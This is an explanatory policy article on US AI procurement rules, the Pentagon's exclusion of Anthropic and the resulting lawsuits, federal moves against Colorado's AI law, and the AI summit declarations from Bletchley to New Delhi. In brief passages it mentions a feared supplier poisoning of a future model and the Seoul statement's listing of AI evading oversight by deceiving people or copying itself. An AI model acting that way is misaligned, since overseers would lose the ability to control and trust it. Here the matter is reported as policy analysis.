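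Most buyers would want a truthful model, though no developer can guarantee one. Neutrality is harder to define, and the order names only one ideology as an example, so vendors may conclude that bias in the other direction matters less. The order also forbids developers to *intentionally* encode partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model that leans left because of its training data might therefore comply, while one whose developer intended the same answers would not, and testing the answers alone can't distinguish the two.

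### From the order to a lost contract

The order reaches a vendor in several steps:

1. Trump gave OMB 120 days to write guidance. OMB issued it on December 11, 2025, three weeks late, as memorandum M-26-04.
2. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to revise their purchasing policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.
3. Agencies put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones.
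4. If a model falls short, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix it.
5. If the vendor fails, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets out these contract terms and calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". A vendor could also owe more than the removal costs. Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring software, notes in *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* that compliance is "material" to eligibility and payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

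The memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to obtain from vendors an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more when they need it, such as details of training, system prompts or the results of bias tests. Vendors don't have to hand over model weights or sensitive technical data.

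Agencies mostly judge compliance from these documents. The government has no standard neutrality test or pass mark, and Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. One vendor could test its model with thousands of matched questions about left-wing and right-wing politicians, another could use 50 easy ones, and both could report that their models are balanced. The lack of a standard makes the order easy to comply with, but it also gives a contracting officer who wants to drop a vendor wide discretion to find its evidence inadequate.

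There are exceptions for national security systems, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* notes, and for models that contractors use only incidentally for administrative work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, the memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB keeps it in force.

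Little is publicly known about how agencies have applied the principles since March 2026, and no agency is known to have ended a contract over them. That month, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for many agencies, proposed a standard clause that combined the principles with permission to use a model for any lawful government purpose. Anthropic had just lost its government business for refusing to give the Pentagon similar permission.

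### How Anthropic lost its government business

The most detailed account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, officials asked the company to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

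On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree and threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network and told every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

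Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of the posts, though neither was an executive order. State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". By comparison, the order on "woke AI" took more than seven months to reach agencies' purchasing policies. The administration did not use that order, which would have given Anthropic time to fix any violation. Instead, on March 3, Hegseth formally excluded the company under two laws meant to protect military systems from compromised suppliers.

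| | Section 3252 of the defense purchasing laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Also "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review such exclusions |
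| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Exclusion set aside | Exclusion in effect |

### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also led the contract talks. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

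Lin held that section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, while Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. She also found that the real motive for the designation was to punish the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

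The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to pause the exclusion, and MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict". Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes Katsas's reasoning. Under the 2018 law, a supplier that shapes a product so it won't perform some function can pose a risk even with "noble intentions". Anthropic shapes Claude each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Katsas accepted that Amodei's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but he held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. He had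 "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deceptive acts, not the honest enforcement of a restriction the government dislikes. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

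The two readings of the laws are compatible, but the two accounts of the motive are much harder to reconcile, and the timing gives some support to each. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, which suggests that the contract term mattered. But Amodei had already been discussing the issue in public for weeks, and a dispute over one term does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

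As a result, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling leaves civilian agencies free to use Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

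### The legal limits on a buyer

Purchasing statutes give the president broad but limited power over contracts. A 1949 law lets him set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system, so any condition he places on contracts needs some connection to that goal. When Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, three federal appeals courts ruled against him and one ruled for him. Trump's "woke AI" order has a stronger legal basis because it concerns the quality of the product itself. Agencies must also keep competition open, restricting it only as far as their needs require or the law authorizes. A vendor could use that rule to challenge an agency that demanded an extreme version of neutrality.

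These statutes did not help Anthropic much. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had no authority to tell agencies to stop using Claude, partly because the company had mentioned the purchasing laws only in passing. She faulted his instruction because it was retaliation and because Anthropic got no hearing.

Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the First Amendment lets the government define what it is paying for, but not use the payment to control what the recipient says elsewhere. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By that logic, an agency can probably insist on a neutral chatbot for its own staff, but it probably can't require the vendor to change the chatbot it sells to the public. The case would be harder if the vendor had only one model, because a requirement for the government's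 copy would in practice change everyone's.

The government can't normally drop a contractor for its opinions either. In 1996, the Supreme Court ruled for a Kansas trash hauler who said he had lost his county contract for criticizing local officials. It told courts to weigh such a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a buyer. Lin thought this test was too lenient on the government in Anthropic's case, because barring other companies from dealing with Anthropic was an exercise of sovereign power, but she found that the government would lose even under that test.

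**Arbitrary exclusion** is a separate problem. A company has a right to be considered for a federal contract on the same terms as others, though not a right to receive one. An agency that wants to bar a contractor normally has to give notice, state its reasons and hear the contractor's reply. It may bar a contractor only to protect the government, not to punish, and usually for no more than three years. Trump's ban had no end date, and Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

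In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before listing it as a Chinese military company. A month later, the panel in Anthropic's case held that urgency justified giving notice afterward. It also considered any violation of the law's own notice rules harmless, because Anthropic had later objected and lost. A chance to object afterward is a weak safeguard, because an official who has publicly announced a "final" decision is unlikely to reverse it.

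### Whether this is buying or regulating

The government's best argument is that a military should not depend on a supplier that can decide which lawful missions its product will support. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned the D.C. Circuit of a "very real prospect of new red lines". If Anthropic could add restrictions to each new model, the Pentagon might find out during a war that a system no longer did what commanders expected. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier. Nobody in the case disputes that the Pentagon may do so, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

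Critics object to the measures the government took beyond switching suppliers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than 100 corporate customers asked about the risk of working with it. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), industry groups argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred a company without due process and harmed the wider technology sector. A threat that large can make a company change its product without any vote in Congress. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat too.

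The critics are right about Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. It would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude even to write advertisements for civilian products, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Keeping Claude out of subcontractors' military work is easier to defend, because their software can end up in the Pentagon's systems.

The "woke AI" order looks much more like ordinary purchasing, since an honest vendor risks at most losing the contract and having to pay for the model's removal. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law gives officials more power over suppliers, including power to impose terms this administration does not favor. A later president could demand stricter safety limits on military AI and exclude a supplier that refused to build them in.

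## The executive order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tells federal officials to work against state AI laws through lawsuits, grant conditions and new federal standards until Congress passes a national law. The federal government can't cancel a state law just because the president objects to it. The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's law on discrimination by automated decision systems. Colorado has since replaced that law with a narrower one, although no court had ruled against the original.

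### What the order tells each agency to do

The order's text in the Federal Register sets deadlines for most of its parts.

| Part of the order | Deadline | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created in January; the department has joined one lawsuit and filed a supporting statement in another |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not confirmed either way |
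| Conditions on broadband grants | March 11, 2026 | Not confirmed either way |
| Review of other grants | None | Not confirmed either way |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Not confirmed either way |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July; no final version known |
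| Proposal for legislation | None | Framework published in March; no resulting statute known |

The Justice Department task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department created another AI task force in November 2026 to coordinate cases against people who misuse AI.

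Commerce's list has no direct effect on the laws it names, but other parts of the order depend on it. The FCC's deadline doesn't start until the list comes out. States on the list would lose access to "non-deployment funds", the money left over after states have paid for networks under a broadband program of about $42 billion. Congress created the program in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it.

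For other grants, agencies have to consider whether they can require states either not to pass conflicting AI laws or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while receiving the money. A law can count as conflicting as soon as the Justice Department challenges it, so a state could lose a grant over a law that a court later upholds.

The order also directs two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft may not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on states' own purchase and use of AI, or, in most cases, on data centers. The advisers can add other exemptions.

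These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the Justice Department can still go to court over a law on an exempt subject. In August 2026 it supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view.

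### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. The clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not a president's policy. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the enforcement priorities and preferences of federal officials do not displace state law. Colorado can therefore enforce its law despite the order, and a company that breaks that law can't use the order as a defense.

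To override a state law, the administration needs a federal statute or a valid regulation that conflicts with it. Congress can displace state law expressly, or a court can infer a conflict if nobody could obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. State laws have very little federal AI law to conflict with, because Congress has not passed a general AI law and the Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule.

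The FCC could try to create a conflict by adopting its own disclosure standard, which would probably target state laws that make developers publish safety frameworks. However, an agency can preempt state law only in areas that Congress has let it regulate, and the FCC mainly regulates communication by wire and radio. Its authority over AI developers looks even weaker than its authority over broadband, where the D.C. Circuit struck down its attempt to block all state net neutrality laws in 2019. The court ruled that way because the FCC had disclaimed the authority it would have needed to impose such rules on broadband itself.

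A claim under the **dormant Commerce Clause** needs no federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read this as an implied limit on the states. A state generally can't favor its own businesses or impose burdens on interstate commerce that are clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Colorado's law treats a developer in Denver the same as one in San Francisco, so a challenger would have to argue that the law's burden is excessive. That became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states.

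**Grant conditions** need authorization from Congress, which Trump's order on sanctuary cities lacked. Even Congress has to state a condition clearly and connect it to the purpose of the grant. In 1987, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Congress had written that condition into a statute, and young drunk drivers were an obvious danger on the roads.

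The 2021 broadband law contains no condition about AI. Trump's order seems to have been written with this problem in mind, because it requires Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the new networks. The connection is thin, since a Colorado rule on tenant-screening software, for example, doesn't make it harder to lay cable. The order withholds the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which may be very little.

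### The FTC's theory of deception

The order's most original legal argument is that some state laws require AI companies to deceive their customers and therefore conflict with federal law, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC's proposed statement is dated July 1, almost four months after the deadline (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The vote was 2–0, and the FTC used Colorado as its example (FTC 2026).

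*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the reasoning. AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's goals. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may be deceiving those users, and it can't use a state law as an excuse. Ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a fact, don't count as deception by themselves.

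A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so judges would have to decide for themselves whether Colorado's law conflicts with the FTC Act. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's assertion that its drug-labeling rules preempted certain state lawsuits.

A more basic problem is that a company could obey both laws by telling users what it has done. The FTC accepts that honest disclosure can prevent deception if it is prominent enough. Arnold & Porter note that the commission might still argue that state laws obstruct federal policy by pressuring companies to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, but that argument is much weaker than showing that Colorado requires companies to lie.

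The theory also fits chatbots better than decision software. The customer for a hiring tool is the employer, who must also obey discrimination law and may want the developer to adjust the tool for that reason. The adjustment seems unlikely to deceive that employer.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the FTC has no power to preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that the First Amendment forbids the agency to judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. The FTC would probably reply that it is only policing misleading commercial claims. That reply would be reasonable in a case about a specific false advertisement, but less so if the FTC had to decide whether an AI system's answer about history was ideologically distorted.

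### What Colorado asked of companies

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls it the broadest state measure on how businesses use AI in hiring, lending, and other important decisions about people. Legislators postponed the law's effective date from February to June 30, 2026.

The law applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in such decisions. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarizes the duties. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or disability. They also had to disclose how they evaluated and reduced those risks. Companies that used the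 systems needed a risk management policy, annual impact assessments and annual reviews.

Trump objects in the order that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a different impact on protected groups. Suppose a lender's software correctly predicts that 5% of applicants in one group and 10% in another will fail to repay, because the second group has lower incomes. The lender will reject more people from the second group. If the developer makes the approval rates equal by changing the second prediction to 5%, that prediction will be false.

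But the developer could instead remove a piece of data that widens the gap while adding little accuracy, or the lender could accept somewhat riskier borrowers from both groups. Neither change would falsify a prediction. The law also covered only *unlawful* differences and required reasonable care, not equal results. Trump's objection therefore describes a bad way of complying with the law, though a nervous developer might have chosen it.

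### The lawsuit against Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. It argued that the law was too vague and would force it to change what its chatbot Grok expresses. xAI also made a dormant Commerce Clause claim, arguing that the law covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident and might require developers to retrain models for the whole country. Its fourth claim was that the law discriminated by exempting AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

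The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and the court agreed. According to Bloomberg Government, this was the administration's first court action to limit state regulation of AI. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) accused states like Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

The order had suggested interstate commerce and preemption as grounds for suing states, but the department's complaint relied only on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. This was probably because the department joined the case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for equal protection cases. It also had no federal AI rule that it could easily claim Colorado was violating.

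The department's stronger argument was against the diversity exemption, because the Supreme Court has become very skeptical of preferences based on race. Its other argument was that liability for unintended disparities pushes companies to design their systems around race and sex, and that doing so is itself discrimination. That argument could apply far beyond AI, including to federal employment law, which has long restricted hiring tests that disproportionately screen out one group without a good business reason. An employer that fixes such a test could also appear to be designing it around race.

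No court has ruled on these questions. On the day the department asked to join the case, it filed a joint motion with xAI and Weiser to pause proceedings while legislators considered a new law. In the motion, Weiser committed not to enforce the old law or any replacement until the state had finished writing rules for it (StateScoop, 2026).

The judge approved the pause on April 27. The *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) gives xAI 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request an injunction. The state can't act on any violation that happens before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling. If Colorado adopts its rules on December 31 and xAI uses all 28 days, the state couldn't act on violations that happen before mid-February 2027, even if the judge rules immediately.

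### The law that replaced it

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, so the 2024 law never took effect. The new law mostly requires companies to inform people and let them contest decisions. Companies must comply starting January 1, 2027.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision | Software that "materially influences" an important decision |
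| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Developers | Disclose how they evaluate and reduce discrimination risks | Give users technical documents on training data, limits and proper use |
| Companies using the system | Risk policy, annual impact assessments and reviews | Notice to the public and three years of records |
| People refused something | Explanation, correction and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction and human review |

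According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a landlord who rejects a tenant partly because of a score from screening software has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The tenant can ask for the personal data behind the score, correct factual errors and request a meaningful review by a person. M-25-21 does not give people turned down by federal agencies a right to such notice.

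Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so tenants can't use it to sue a landlord who ignores it. Until 2030, the state must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

The administration can claim some credit for the change, but probably not much. Legislators introduced the new bill on May 1, a week after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, and passed it in under two weeks. The speed suggests the lawsuit helped. But legislators had been trying to revise the old law since 2024, well before Trump's order, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new bill passed 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, so its support extended far beyond those who agreed with Trump.

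The federal objections continued after the change. In a proposal published seven weeks later, the FTC argues that the new law could still make developers liable for discrimination by their customers, and so encourage developers to distort their models. The new law sets out how courts divide fault between developers and the companies that use their systems, but only in cases under existing discrimination law. The Justice Department needs to rewrite its complaint because it attacks a duty of care that Colorado has repealed.

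### Costly patchwork or necessary stopgap

Trump argues in his order that a patchwork of 50 state regimes makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The US Chamber of Commerce makes the case in more detail in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), objecting that Colorado's draft rules would make companies name their data sources, including those their suppliers use. The state has not estimated what compliance would cost, and Crenshaw wants companies to have at least a year to prepare after the rules become final.

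Crenshaw's best example is the draft's test for whether software influenced a decision. The draft presumes influence if a person looked at the software's output and the decision matched it. A manager who studied an application carefully and happened to agree with the software would have to show that the decision was independent. This is a real burden, though federal agencies have often used the narrower "principal basis" test to avoid safeguards.

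California's rules for automated decisions, which start on the same day, illustrate the patchwork of state laws. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use, and only software that replaces human judgment, while Colorado's cover organizations of any size and also software that assists human judgment. A small company whose manager uses software to rank job applicants would probably have duties in Colorado and none in California. A large employer that lets software reject applicants would have duties in both states, but would have to give applicants different notices and different rights in each.

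Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has left a gap, an argument that 40 state attorneys general from both parties made in a May 2025 letter opposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Many state officials would welcome federal rules. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in September that Keith Ellison had joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asking Congress for a comprehensive framework (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). These officials disagree with Trump mainly about whether states should have to wait for Congress to act.

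In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that offers a possible compromise. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Much of Colorado's law might survive because it mainly regulates how companies use software to make decisions.

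It would be sensible to treat state rules on training AI models differently from state rules on how employers and landlords use them. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so conflicting state rules on training could be very expensive. Employers and landlords already follow different state laws on wages and leases, and can adapt a notice or an appeals process much more easily. Blocking Colorado's law without a federal replacement would reduce their paperwork, but people refused a job or a home would lose a right to human review that no general federal law gives them.

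## What governments agreed at the AI summits and in direct talks

Trump opposes global rules on AI, though he complains that companies face 50 different sets of state AI rules. He took this position at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Instead of adopting global rules, governments have endorsed declarations at four summits, and the United States and China have reached a few understandings of their own. None of these texts is legally binding, and very few phrases in them commit a government to anything outsiders could check.

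### What the four declarations ask for

| Summit | Who signed | What it asks of states | Promise that outsiders could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study the risks of frontier AI together and write policies to match | Meet again in 2024 | They met in Seoul |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Cooperate on safety research and testing | An "ambition" to propose thresholds for severe risk before Paris | No joint proposal known |
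| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Widen access to AI and make it sustainable | Set up a platform for public interest AI and observatories on energy and jobs | At least partly kept |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations at first, later 91 | Share the benefits of AI | None | |

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from people misusing or losing control of the most capable models. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies on them, including tools for safety testing. But each country could choose its own approach "based on national circumstances", so almost any policy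 would comply. The signatories gave a date only for their next meeting, which they expected to hold in 2024. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

On the second day, a smaller group went a little further than the main declaration. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, recognized the importance of governments and developers working together on safety tests. China had signed the declaration but was not in this group.

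The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The ministers' statement, one of three texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is more specific than any other summit text. It names two AI abilities that could create severe risks: helping people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement. The consultancy Access Partnership notes that China had taken part in the discussions.

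The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody reduced them, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made this plan sound firmer than it was by announcing that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". The Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

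That statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) among others, lists priorities such as reducing digital divides and avoiding market concentration. On safety, it mostly praises the two earlier summits, yet it contains more that outsiders can check than the Bletchley Declaration does. Some of the participants launched a platform to fund AI in the public interest, and the International Energy Agency opened an observatory on AI's energy use two months later. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the think tank CSIS still found the concrete actions "comparatively few", and none of them dealt with dangerous models.

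*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) commits governments to even less. They "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI and "recognize" a shared library of safety tools and benchmarks. Taking note of the charter does not oblige a government to join, fund or follow it. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and sets no deadlines, so a country probably could not breach it.

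Diplomats had finished nearly all of the summit declaration before delegates arrived. A draft dated February 10, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text.

### How many governments signed in New Delhi

News reports give several figures for New Delhi, mostly because countries kept joining and some reports counted only countries.

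| Date in February 2026 | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | At least 70 | The Indian technology minister's forecast |
| 21st | 88 | 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency |
| Undated embassy list | 89 | The same, plus Bangladesh |
| 24th | 91 | The same, plus Costa Rica and Guatemala |

The forecast comes from Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. India's public broadcaster gave the total of 88 in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) broke it down into countries and organizations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports the three late additions, so the best current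 figure is 89 countries and two organizations. The 91 already include the United States, although Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) says it "joined 91 countries and international organizations", which could suggest a total of 92.

Counts for Paris also vary. Canada's list has 58 countries and Law Gazette counts 60 national governments, plus the EU and the African Union in both cases.

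### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The British government gave two reasons for not signing the Paris statement. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* agreed with much of the statement but said that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found it hard to see what the government could disagree with in the text.

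Britain's explanation for not signing in Paris looks weaker after New Delhi, where it signed a declaration that has even less on global governance and does not mention national security. Perhaps the government had lowered its expectations by then. It seems at least as likely that Britain did not want to sign in Paris without the United States, despite what Downing Street said, though no public document proves this.

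The United States gave no official reason for refusing in Paris. According to CSIS, the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

A year later, American officials still opposed international rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios told delegates in New Delhi, according to the White House's record of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He also urged countries not to join international efforts that are "purely symbolic". The United States then endorsed a declaration that many people would describe as purely symbolic.

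The most likely explanation is that the text had changed to suit Washington. The New Delhi declaration omits the Paris statement's references to several UN agreements and its call for gender equality, and it promises to respect "national sovereignty" and praises "industry-led voluntary measures". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that the word "inclusivity" is missing even though India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had made it a central theme. The February 10 draft already has the new name, so India had made that concession well before the summit.

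The US also had a commercial reason to sign. Kratsios had come to promote a program that helps other countries buy American chips, cloud services and models, and refusing to sign the host's declaration would have made that harder. The summit coincided with India joining Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Brookings is more hopeful and suggests that the signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, but it is weak evidence of that because the declaration commits its signatories to nothing.

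### From catastrophic risk to growth and access

The change of subject shows in the wording of the summit texts. The Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" or "risks" more than 15 times. The Paris statement uses "risks" once, about threats to reliable information, and the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention risk or safety at all.

The summits also grew. Britain invited about 100 people to Bletchley. More than 1,000 attended in Paris, where President Emmanuel Macron announced over €109 billion of investment in French AI. India opened its summit to the public and drew around 300,000 people. Perrigo describes the last two summits as trade fairs for the host country as much as diplomatic meetings.

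Critics think this defeated the purpose of the summits. Governments had started meeting because they feared that companies were building something dangerous, but their declarations covered the danger less and less while frontier models became much more capable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, urged countries not to sign in Paris, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called that summit a "missed opportunity". After New Delhi, critics quoted in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, said the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

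Australia's long wait to hear about the Medicare break-in of June 2026 supports the critics. Australia and the United States had both signed a text in Seoul that listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps they might take together. A later summit could have turned that into a promise to warn one another, with a named contact in each government, but the next two declarations did not mention monitoring harms or incidents.

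Defenders of the newer summits reply that Bletchley was mostly a meeting of rich countries. Only three African countries signed there, compared with 12 on the embassy's list for New Delhi. Most governments' immediate worry is that their people will have no access to AI, or access only to systems that work badly in their languages. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the Indian summit's focus on welfare and happiness, and doubted that a credible summit in the West would have chosen it.

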